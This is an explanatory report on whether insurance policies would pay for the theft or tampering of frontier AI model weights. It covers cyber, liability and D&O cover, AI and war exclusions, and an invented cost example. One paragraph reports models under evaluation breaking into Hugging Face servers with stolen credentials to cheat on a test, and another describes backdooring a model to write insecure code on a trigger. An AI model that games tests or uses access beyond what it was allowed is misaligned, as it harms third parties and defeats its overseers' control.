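# Can insurance cover catastrophic losses from the theft or compromise of AI models?

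## What could be lost when an AI model is stolen, and what makes a loss insurable?

A handful of companies, usually called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. A model's weights are the learned numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the files where the lab stores these weights, and has suitable hardware, can run the model without the lab's permission or knowledge, and could use it to cause damage far greater than the lab's own losses.

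Businesses usually deal with rare, large losses by insuring against them. An insurer that covered model theft could compensate victims, and the price it charged each lab might show outsiders how well that lab protects its models. The second idea has some precedent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites American car insurers, who funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute rates cars by crash-testing them, and for decades its ratings have influenced how manufacturers design for safety. Whether insurers could do the same for AI models depends on what could be lost and what conditions a risk must meet before insurers will cover it.

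### Copying, tampering and unauthorised use

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights. The original stays where it was, so the lab may never notice. Weights are easier to guard than the techniques used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that a lab can isolate weights on secured servers, while its techniques are scattered over code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. However, a thief who studies stolen weights can work out some of the techniques that produced them.

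Model compromise means tampering with a model, planting hidden behaviour in it, or gaining unauthorised control of its use. An attacker with write access to a lab's systems could alter the weights or the training data so that the model works normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation, and then, for example, writes insecure code. The lab would keep selling the altered model.

Gaining control of a model's use is much easier than stealing its weights. The attacker steals a customer's login credentials and runs the model at that customer's expense. Criminals already do this on a commercial scale. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's investigators call the practice "LLMjacking" and have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million at some organisations before anyone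 cut off the access.

Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a more capable one, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* explains. Politicians and reporters often call it theft, although nobody copies the original model's weights. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk, the agencies estimate that this involved billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of exchanges. Distillation is awkward for insurers because a lab can lose some of its commercial lead without any break-in that would count as an insured event.

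### The chain of losses

The first expense is finding out what happened. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. It hired outside investigators, revoked credentials, notified affected customers and temporarily switched off some services. A frontier lab that suspected its model weights had been stolen would have to do the same work on a larger scale. It would also need lawyers to deal with customers, regulators and the police, and it might have to check whether the intruder had changed the model as well as copied it.

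Lost commercial value is much harder to put a figure on. The loss of a burnt warehouse can be measured by the cost of rebuilding it, but a lab whose model is copied still has the model and can still sell access to it. The lab loses exclusivity, and how much that is worth depends on the thief. A rival company running the copy could undercut the lab's prices, while a spy service that kept the copy for its own use might take away no customers. The model's age also matters, because labs replace their models often and a copy of last year's is worth less.

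The theft or compromise of a model can also harm outsiders. Labs monitor how customers use their models and try to stop dangerous uses. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) listed cyberattacks, scams and child sexual abuse material among the things people use AI for, and said labs' efforts to detect and prevent misuse have had mixed success. A thief escapes this monitoring because the stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines. If a model is tampered with, the harm instead reaches customers' systems through the lab's own product, which they trusted.

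An incident in July 2026 suggests how a capable model could harm a third party. According to OpenAI, models it was evaluating gained access to the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers that would let them cheat on the test. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. Nobody had stolen a model, and the two companies' security teams caught the activity. If someone used stolen weights to mount an attack, no security team on the attacker's side would be watching for the problem.

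This kind of harm falls first on people outside the lab. It becomes the lab's loss only if the victims win in court or the lab settles, and the lab can pay no more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages it could owe.

### Who might attack, and what is on the public record

Criminals want something they can sell or hold to ransom. Insiders already have some of the access that others must break in to get. State intelligence services have the most money, skill and patience, and may want the model for its own sake. The standard work on securing model weights is a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the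 security firm that helped write it. The report also sets out five corresponding levels of security. In the later RAND study, experts consulted on the theft of know-how rated human spying and weak personnel controls as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including the least capable.

Few thefts of model weights had been confirmed by December 2026. The closest recent case is the break-ins at Fireworks, which the company attributed to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. In the second break-in, the intruders came through an outside cloud provider and reached Fireworks' development machines. According to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), the company's notice said they accessed data that included unfinished model weights and fragments of datasets. These belonged to a few of Fireworks' customers, and the weights were not from a frontier lab's own model. The best-known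 leak happened in March 2023, when copies of LLaMA, which Meta was giving only to approved researchers, spread over file-sharing networks.

Other cases involve the labs more directly, but not their weights. US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In November 2025 hackers who had breached Mixpanel, a supplier of OpenAI, got the names, email addresses and locations of some OpenAI users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the September 2026 advisory concerned distillation by companies rather than states, though the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

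No one has confirmed in any of these cases that an outsider broke into a frontier lab and copied its leading model. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because copying leaves the original in place, a state intelligence service that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet, and a lab that found out might not want to announce it.

### How an insurance contract works

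An insurer promises to pay for certain losses in return for a yearly payment, the premium. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, while third-party cover, or liability insurance, pays what the policyholder owes to others. Policies against hacking commonly combine the two. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) lists crisis management, business interruption, damaged data and extortion under first-party cover, and claims over leaked personal information or harm to other people's systems under third-party cover.

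Three contract terms determine how much of a loss the insurer pays. The retention is the first part of any loss, which the policyholder bears. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from coverage, such as damage from war.

Limits matter most when a few losses dwarf the rest, as they do in hacking. Biener and his co-authors collected 994 cyber losses from a database of publicly reported cases up to 2009. Half of the losses were below $1.9 million, and a policy with a $50 million limit would have paid 92% of them in full. Yet the average was $40.5 million, because of a few enormous ones. A single case of $13.3 billion makes up about a third of the total. (It was money laundering through a Bank of China branch whose staff had manipulated the controls, which shows how broad the category was.)

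To set a premium, an insurer starts with the pure premium, which is the expected yearly payout. It multiplies each possible payout by its probability and adds the results, so a 1% chance of paying $10 million gives a pure premium of $100,000. The insurer then adds amounts for expenses, profit, the cost of the capital it must hold against bad years, and the possibility that its estimate is wrong.

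This works because of pooling. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It should expect 100 claims, or $100 million. If the claims are independent of each other, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), about 10 claims, so the total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million. Now suppose instead that a single event, with a 1% chance of happening each year, would cause all 10,000 customers to claim at once, and that there are no other claims. The expected payout is still $100 million, but the insurer would pay $10 billion in one year out of 100, on average, and nothing in the others. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for losses on many policies from one cause at the same time. They guard against it partly with reinsurance, which is insurance they buy for themselves.

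Insurance also gives policyholders less reason to prevent losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. One remedy is a retention, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays.

### Berliner's criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk, and the industry still uses them. Five concern the statistics of the losses, two concern the market, and two concern society. The wording below draws on Biener and colleagues and on a 2025 report by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank.

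| Criterion | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance, independently of each other and with some predictability |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst single event would not endanger the insurer's solvency |
| Average loss per event | The typical claim is moderate in size |
| Loss exposure | Losses occur often enough for the insurer to estimate and spread them |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard, and the tendency of the worst risks to seek the most cover (adverse selection), stay within bounds |
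| Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and capital, and customers can afford it |
| Cover limits | The limit is high enough for the policy to be worth buying |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values and rewards no crime |
| Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover and is reasonably stable |

The number of insurability criteria varies by source. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, start with eight and condense them to six. Applying the criteria also takes judgment, and the Geneva Association calls its own application of them to generative AI "inherently subjective".

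The criteria can also conflict. An insurer can make almost any maximum loss manageable by setting a low limit, and Biener and colleagues count that in favour of cyber risk's insurability. They also observe that insurers who are unsure about average losses set high deductibles (also called retentions) and low limits, which leaves the policies of little value to the companies they are meant for. A low limit can therefore help a risk meet the criterion on maximum loss while making it harder to meet the one on cover limits.

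### A running example

The calculations in later sections use an invented lab. All its numbers are made up, not estimates. Only the policy limit has a real counterpart. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks.

| Item | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Retention | $25 million |
| Policy limit, above the retention | $300 million |
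| Yearly chance of theft by criminals | 1% |
| Yearly chance of theft by a state | 4% |
| Response costs of any theft | $150 million |
| Lost model value in any theft | $2 billion |
| Share of thefts that lead to harm to outsiders | 1 in 10 |
| Size of that harm | $20 billion |
| Share of those cases in which courts hold the lab liable | 30% |

For simplicity, this estimate assumes at most one theft a year and the same consequences whoever the thief is. The yearly chance of a theft is then 5%, or one year in 20. The yearly chance of a theft that harms outsiders is a tenth of that, 0.5%, and the chance that the lab is also liable for the harm is 0.15%, or about one year in 670.

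Nine in ten thefts cost the lab $2.15 billion and cost outsiders nothing. The remaining one in ten also causes outsiders $20 billion in losses, for a total of $22.15 billion, and outsiders bear their share unless a court orders the lab to pay it.

This example assumes that the policy covers these losses, though the wording of a real policy might not. On a claim for the response costs alone, the lab would pay the first $25 million, which is its retention, and the insurer would pay the other $125 million. On a liability claim for the whole $20 billion, the insurer would pay its limit of $300 million, and the lab would have to find the remaining $19.7 billion or default.

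## Would the insurance that labs already buy pay for stolen weights?

No standard insurance policy exists for model theft. A lab whose weights were stolen would have to claim under policies written for other risks, such as hacking, faulty products, injuries and lawsuits against executives. Insurers would probably pay much of the cost of responding to the break-in. They would be much less likely to pay for the model's lost value, because many policies exclude the value of trade secrets, and some pay only if the policyholder no longer has what was taken.

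The table shows how the main types of policy usually work. Large companies negotiate their own wording and labs do not publish their policies, so a lab's actual policy could cover more or less than the table shows.

| Policy | What triggers payment | What it might pay after a weight theft | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, first-party | A breach of the lab's own systems | Investigators, lawyers, ransom | No payment for the value of the data |
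| Cyber liability | A claim that the lab's poor security harmed someone | Claims by customers whose files the thief also took | Later attacks run on the thief's machines |
| Technology errors and omissions | A claim that the lab's product or service failed | Customers' losses, especially from a tampered model | Victims of a thief are not customers |
| General liability | A claim for injury or for damage to physical property | Physical harm done with a stolen model | Exclusions for confidential data and generative AI |
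| Directors' and officers' | A claim that executives acted wrongly | Investors' lawsuits | Pays for the lawsuit, not for the model |
| Intellectual property | Usually a claim that the lab infringed someone's rights | Sometimes the cost of suing the thief | Rarely pays for a stolen secret's value |

### Does a copy count as a loss?

Older kinds of insurance often would not pay for stolen weights. Property policies generally require physical loss or damage, and copying a file causes neither. Crime policies cover theft, but whether that includes copying weights depends on how the policy defines theft. ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard forms that many American insurers use. Its commercial crime form defines theft as "the unlawful taking of property to the deprivation of the Insured". An insurer could object that a lab still has its weights after someone copies them.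 The form also limits most insured property to tangible things and excludes losses from the disclosure of trade secrets.

A similar problem arose in the American criminal case against Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who uploaded some of Goldman Sachs's trading code to an outside server before leaving the bank. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned his conviction, partly because it found that the code was not stolen "goods" under the statute. The court reasoned that he had not taken physical control of anything or deprived Goldman of the use of its code. The ruling does not govern insurance contracts, but an insurer could make much the same argument to contest a claim for copied weights.

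The usual trigger for a cyber policy is unauthorised access to a computer system, whether or not anything has gone missing. A lab could therefore have a valid claim on the day it discovers the intruder, but the difficulty is in which losses the insurer then pays for.

### The lab's own losses

First-party cyber cover typically pays for outside investigators, lawyers, public relations and the notification of people whose data leaked. Most of the response to a weight theft is work of this kind. An insurer could dispute the claim, however, because parts of the cover may apply only if personal information leaked, and a file of weights is not obviously personal information. A lab would want a policy that pays for investigators after any security breach. It would also have to discover the theft while it still had cover, and report it in time.

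Beazley, a large cyber insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, has published a policy form that pays to restore data but not for lost profits, royalties or market share related to data such as trade secrets. A clause like this would exclude nearly all of a lab's commercial loss if its weights were copied, because the lab would have no data to restore and the damage would come from losing exclusive use of the model.

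Insurers have good reason to write such clauses. A trade secret has no market price, and its owner knows far more than the insurer about its value. The owner might also attribute a rival's success to the theft when the rival simply had a better product. These problems of information and moral hazard would be severe for a model that the lab plans to replace within months.

Business-interruption cover would not pay for sales that a lab later lost to a company running its stolen model. It pays only for income lost while a breach keeps systems from working, perhaps including a shutdown that the lab orders to contain an attack. If a lab took its service offline for three days to look for the intruder, it might recover some of those three days' income.

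A lab's insurance could pay out more if the thief demands money. Cyber policies commonly cover extortion, including threats to publish confidential files, so the insurer might pay for negotiators and, where legal, a ransom. But the criminals could still keep a copy of the weights after being paid. A state intelligence service that wants the model for its own use would probably never make a demand.

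Tampering also fits these policies better than copying does. If an intruder corrupts the weights, the lab can restore them from a clean backup, and the policy covers the cost of restoration. The claim becomes harder if the lab cannot tell which backup is clean. Some policies then pay only for the work of establishing that restoration is impossible, so the lab would have to pay to train the model again.

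### Claims by customers and victims

Cyber liability insurance covers claims that the policyholder's poor security harmed someone else. In the Fireworks break-ins, for example, intruders reached unfinished weights that belonged to customers. If a customer loses control of confidential property that a supplier was holding, its claim against the supplier is close to what this insurance is for. A lab facing such a claim would still need to check whether "confidential information" in its policy includes business secrets as well as personal records.

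People harmed by a thief's later use of a frontier model are in a weaker position. Cyber liability policies typically cover harm that spreads from the policyholder's own systems, such as malicious code that infects a client. Someone who has copied the weights can attack from other machines, months later, with code that never passed through the lab. Cyber policies also tend to exclude bodily injury and damage to physical property, on the theory that other policies deal with those. (Whether a court would hold the lab responsible at all is a separate question, and no liability insurer pays if the answer is no.)

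Technology errors-and-omissions cover, or tech E&O, pays when a customer loses money because a product or service failed. Companies often buy it together with cyber liability. It would suit a case where an attacker planted hidden behaviour in a model and the lab kept selling it. It would do little for a hospital attacked with a stolen copy, because the hospital might not be the lab's customer. Leung and colleagues, who surveyed the market for AI cover, note that tech E&O policies often exclude AI that a company builds in-house, or insure too little of it.

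A lab may also promise in its contracts to compensate customers for certain losses, but tech E&O policies often exclude liability that exists only because the policyholder agreed to it. Even when a policy covers such a promise, it pays only up to a limit, and the promise itself may have none. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company disclosed uncapped indemnities of this kind.

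Nearly every business has general liability insurance, which covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a group of other wrongs that includes defamation. ISO's standard form states that "electronic data is not tangible property", so wiping a victim's files would not count as property damage, though burning out its generators would. If someone used a stolen model to sabotage a power station, general liability might seem the right policy to claim on.

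But an endorsement (an add-on clause) that ISO introduced in 2014 could defeat that claim. It excludes damages arising out of access to or disclosure of any organisation's confidential information, and it lists trade secrets among the examples. The drafters had data breaches in mind, but read literally, the clause also applies to physical injuries traceable to the theft of a trade secret, and a lab's weights are very likely to be a trade secret. So an insurer could refuse the power station claim without relying on an AI exclusion.

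### Lawsuits by investors, and intellectual-property cover

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays to defend and settle claims that a company's leaders acted wrongly. After a weight theft, shareholders might allege that executives neglected security or exaggerated it, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, cites a precedent from ordinary hacking, the American securities regulator's 2021 settlement with the publisher Pearson over misleading statements about a breach. D&O cover could be valuable to a listed lab, but it would pay the investors and their lawyers. It would not replace the investors' stake in a model that is now less exclusive. It also usually excludes fines and deliberate fraud. Anthropic's filing disclosed rising D&O costs, according to Sellers.

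Most intellectual-property insurance covers the legal defence of a company accused of infringement, so it would not pay a lab for stolen weights. In the survey by Leung and colleagues, the products in this category come from two specialist insurers, Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC, and are labelled as IP defence. Another type of policy pays the policyholder's legal costs of suing an infringer, which would help a lab only if it could identify the thief and sue somewhere that would enforce a judgment. A few specialist firms have marketed cover for the value of trade secrets themselves, which comes closest to what a lab needs, but there is no public sign that any insurer has offered it at the scale of a frontier model.

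### The new AI exclusions

Since late 2025, insurers have been adding explicit AI exclusions. The most widely available come from ISO, which published three optional general liability endorsements that took effect in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). More insurers have since asked state regulators for permission to use the forms.

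It is unclear how many policies now contain them. More than 80% of American property and casualty policies use some ISO form, but Hinton reports that RAND, which studied insurers' filings in 2026, has no data on how many insurers have adopted these three. CSIS cites April 2026 reporting that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages.

"Arising out of" can be a very broad phrase in an insurance contract, often requiring only some causal link. On that reading, sabotage planned by a stolen model would probably arise out of generative AI. Leung and colleagues classified the ISO forms more cautiously, counting only three of the 55 threats they considered as clearly excluded, but they warn that the forms could exclude far more in practice.

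W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote an even broader exclusion. It was the first to be called "absolute", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, and applies to several specialist kinds of liability cover, including D&O. According to Hinton, it excludes claims related to the use and development of AI, relationships with AI vendors, staff training, compliance with AI rules, and public statements about the company's AI. An investor lawsuit that accused a lab of overstating the security of its models would probably fall under at least one of these categories.

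A lab could hardly accept such a clause, since everything it does involves developing AI. Rough Notes, an insurance trade magazine, argues that an absolute exclusion would void nearly all cover even for ordinary companies, because AI is now built into so much software. The magazine expects insurers to start with broad exclusions and then sell back limited cover. Chubb, for instance, covers some AI-related losses but excludes incidents that cause widespread losses at the same time. QBE offers a separate limit for fines under the European Union's AI Act, worth at most 2.5% of the insured limit. Similar terms might cover a lab for small incidents but not for catastrophic ones.

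### What silence in a policy means

Most policies still do not mention AI. In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which tried to establish where insurers stand on AI. According to Hinton, they read the policy forms that insurers file with American state regulators, along with AI incident databases, federal lawsuit records and state laws.

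RAND sorted insurers into three groups, though one company can be in different groups for different kinds of policy. Some insurers, such as Berkley, exclude AI losses. Others expressly cover certain losses. Munich Re insures against underperforming models, among other things, and AXA XL added cover for the poisoning of training data in late 2024. The largest group has not said how its policies treat AI losses. RAND identified this group by elimination and inferred its size from the absence of other filings.

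A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for a loss, though there is a good chance of a dispute. AI's involvement alone doesn't exclude a loss that the policy would ordinarily cover. But the wording predates these risks, so the two sides may disagree about what caused the loss or how an old exclusion applies. American courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, although this rule may help a large company less if it negotiated its own terms. Lloyd's had the same problem with hacking and required many property insurers to state by 2020 whether they covered it. The law firm Fenwick expects "silent AI", where policies neither include nor exclude AI explicitly, to end in a similar way.

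Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that existing liability policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated. They expect express AI cover to grow the way cyber insurance grew from a small business into a $16.6 billion one in the United States. They may well be right about ordinary claims, such as a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice. Weight theft is a harder case for their argument because existing policies already address the most important parts of it in their clauses on trade secrets and electronic data. Those clauses predate concerns about AI and would still apply if insurers removed every AI exclusion.

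RAND's evidence also applies less to frontier labs than to other businesses. The filings come from the "admitted" market, where state regulators review insurers' forms. Insurers often cover large or unusual risks in the surplus-lines market instead, where they generally do not have to file their forms for approval. RAND found no standalone AI policy in the admitted filings, although several are on sale. The claims and incidents that RAND examined mostly concern problems other than stolen weights. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 were about intellectual property or improper training by developers, and 599 of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes.

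### Model theft in the threat matrix

Leung and colleagues produced the most detailed public map of the market. In May 2026 they compared 55 AI-related threats with 14 products that expressly cover AI, six conventional types of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently marked each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, then settled disagreements by discussion. They found no public position in about two-thirds of the combinations. Of the other 461, they marked 53% as covered, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded.

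The 55 threats do not include copying weight files. The nearest is "model extraction", which usually means reconstructing a model by sending it large numbers of questions, so it is closer to distillation. It has six marks for express cover and two for exclusion. Armilla and AIUC, two firms that specialise in AI insurance, are among those marked as covering it. Another entry, "compromised foundation model", has four marks for cover, two for silence and two for exclusion.

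These marks are weak evidence that an insurer would pay a lab for stolen weights. Leung and colleagues worked mainly from marketing material and public filings rather than signed contracts, and they describe their count of covered threats as an upper bound. A mark also does not show which of a threat's consequences are covered. A policy could cover a customer's lawsuit after a model extraction but not the developer's lost sales, and the matrix would still list model extraction as covered.

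The coverage limits are also small. The survey lists Armilla's liability cover at up to $25 million and AIUC's at $50 million. In the running example, Armilla's full limit would only equal the lab's retention, and the response to a theft alone costs $150 million. These policies may suit a company that uses AI agents in its business, but they were not built for one that trains frontier models.

### What is known about the labs' own insurance

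Labs disclose very little about their insurance. The best-known figure is OpenAI's $300 million of cover, which the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, but one person familiar with the policy told the paper that the amount was much lower. All the story's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from multibillion-dollar lawsuits. No public information shows whether the policy would pay for stolen weights.

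Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI had considered two ways to make up the difference. One was self-insurance, which meant setting aside its own money, in this case from investors. The other was a captive, an insurance company owned by its policyholder. A captive can offer coverage that outside insurers refuse, so it could in principle cover the value of stolen weights. But the lab would still bear the loss unless the captive bought reinsurance, and a reinsurer would have the same doubts as any other insurer.

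Anthropic has already had a claim that was too large for its insurance. In 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books, and Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Sellers confirms from the later share filing that insurance did not pay the whole amount, but how much it paid is not public. The settlement was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. The case concerned copyright rather than theft by an outsider, so it doesn't show how an insurer would treat stolen weights.

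The most direct statement from any lab is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. In the original version of October 26, Anthropic warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

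This warning is limited evidence. Lawyers list everything that might go wrong in such documents, partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, and the warning is about AI incidents in general. But Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, had made the same point in 2025, when he told the *Financial Times* that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models.

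A rich lab may not need much insurance for its own losses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, more than 400 times the disputed $300 million. For such a company, the investigators and lawyers that come with even a large cyber policy are worth more than the payout. But nothing obliges a lab to set money aside for people whom a thief might harm, and Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

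### Paid, disputed and unpaid losses in the running example

In this example, the lab has one policy whose cyber and liability cover share the $300 million limit above the $25 million retention, and the insurer pays response costs first. The table does not account for exclusions for war and state-backed attacks.

| Loss | Probably paid by the insurer | Disputed | Not paid by the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
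| Response costs, $150 million | $125 million | – | $25 million |
| Lost model value, $2 billion | – | – | $2 billion |
| Harm to outsiders, $20 billion, if courts hold the lab liable | – | $175 million | $19.825 billion |
| Harm to outsiders, $20 billion, if they do not | – | – | $20 billion |

The $125 million counts as paid because cyber insurers expect to pay for investigation and legal work, though they could still dispute individual bills. The $2 billion counts as unpaid because policies usually don't cover the lost value of trade secrets. A specially negotiated clause could cover that loss up to the policy limit, but any payment for it would leave less for victims.

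Coverage is uncertain only for the liability claim. The insurer could argue that the attack came from someone else's machines, that it caused physical damage, which a cyber policy excludes, or that an AI exclusion applies. Even if the insurer lost on every point, it would owe only the $175 million left under the policy limit.

Nine out of ten thefts harm no outsiders, and in those the insurer therefore pays about 6% of the total loss of $2.15 billion. When a theft does harm outsiders, the total loss is $22.15 billion, and the insurer pays about 0.6% of it if the lab is not liable and at most 1.4% if the lab is liable.

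## Do exclusions for war and state-backed attacks remove the most likely thief?

In the running example, states commit four out of five thefts, and many cyber policies exclude at least some attacks by states. How much cover the lab loses depends on the clause in its policy. The strictest standard clause excludes any copying of files by a state. Most of the others exclude a peacetime attack only if it does major harm to a country, which a quiet theft may never do. Under either kind of clause, the insurer has to prove that a state was responsible.

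Insurers exclude war because it can cause more losses at once than the industry could pay. *Cyber insurance*, a guide from the insurance broker Lockton, warns that such losses could threaten the viability of the global insurance market. Insurers wrote the older exclusions for wars fought by armies. Hacking made them harder to apply, because a state can now do enormous damage in peacetime without sending soldiers.

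### NotPetya and the old war exclusion

The leading dispute arose from NotPetya, malicious software that struck in June 2017. Attackers broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E. Doc, a program that businesses in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government, and hid NotPetya in the program's updates. The software scrambled files and demanded a ransom, but most victims could not get their files back. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil producer Rosneft. The American and British governments blamed Russia in 2018.

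One of the companies hit was the American drug maker Merck. According to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance, which expressly covered the destruction of computer data. Its 26 policies had combined limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible.

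The insurers refused to pay. Their policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents, and a consultant they hired concluded with high confidence that the attackers were very likely working for Russia. Many of the insurers later settled, and by the time of the appeal eight were left, with $699,475,000 in dispute.

Merck won in both courts. The trial judge noted in December 2021 that no court had applied such an exclusion to anything like these facts. Insurers knew that states hacked companies and had left the wording almost unchanged for years, so Merck could reasonably expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. The appeals court agreed in May 2023. Sims (2023), in *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*, quotes the judges' objection that the insurers' reading stretched "hostile" to its outer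 limit. According to Carrier Management (2023), the court held that the exclusion applies only when military action is involved. Neither court decided whether Russia was responsible, and better evidence about the attackers would not have helped the insurers, who lost on the meaning of the wording.

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the parties settled in January 2024, just before the scheduled oral argument. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) notes that a ruling could have set a national precedent. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the parties did not disclose the terms.

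A similar case ended in a settlement in 2022, without any ruling on the exclusion. The snack company Mondelez had sued Zurich, its property insurer, in October 2018 over more than $100 million in NotPetya losses. According to Ferland's article on the lawsuit, Zurich was the first insurer to use a war exclusion to refuse a claim for an allegedly state-sponsored hack.

Some lawyers think the New Jersey courts were wrong. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, which argues the insurers' side, objects that the trial judge ignored the ordinary meaning of "hostile" and read in the word "traditional", which the exclusion does not contain. The objection has some force because the exclusion expressly applied in peacetime. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) says an English court might well reach a different conclusion on the same analysis.

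The old wording still matters because many cyber policies sold outside Lloyd's of London have war exclusions identical or close to NMA 464, a clause that predates the Second World War, according to Simmons & Simmons. A lab with such a policy would be fairly well placed to claim for a state-backed theft. The New Jersey courts did not consider NotPetya warlike enough to be excluded, so copying a file and leaving everything else working seems unlikely to qualify.

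### What Lloyd's requires

Lloyd's is a marketplace in which groups of investors, called syndicates, insure large and unusual risks. In August 2022 it told the syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. At a minimum, each policy had to exclude war and any state-backed attack that significantly impairs a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Each policy also had to specify whether it covered computers outside the affected country and set out a robust way to decide which state was behind an attack.

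The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in that marketplace, published four model clauses in November 2021, numbered LMA 5564 to 5567, and revised them in January 2023. Each now has an A version, which includes a paragraph on attribution (deciding who carried out the attack), and a B version, which omits it. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* compares the revised clauses, which all use the term "cyber operation" for a state's hacking.

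| Clause, 2023 version | War, and cyber operations that are part of it | Other cyber operations that do major harm to a country | All remaining cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMA 5564 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| LMA 5565 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered up to a special limit, or not at all if the parties leave it blank |
| LMA 5566 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered up to the ordinary policy limit |
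| LMA 5567 | Excluded | Excluded, except for effects on the policyholder's systems outside that country | Covered up to the ordinary policy limit |

"Covered" here means only that the exclusion does not apply, so the lab would still have to satisfy the policy's other terms. The last column matters most for a quiet theft. If the lab in the running example had LMA 5564, its insurer would pay nothing towards the $150 million cost of responding to a theft by a state. Under LMA 5566 the insurer would pay $125 million, as it would if the thief were a criminal. Under LMA 5565 the payment depends on an amount that the parties write in. If they chose $50 million, the insurer would pay that.

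### Does copying count as a cyber operation?

The two versions differ on whether copying information counts as a cyber operation. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2021), the original LMA 5564, defines a cyber operation as a state's use of a computer to "disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information". The list does not include copying. A lab whose policy used this version could argue that an intelligence service that copied its weights had done none of those things, so even the strictest of the four clauses did not apply.

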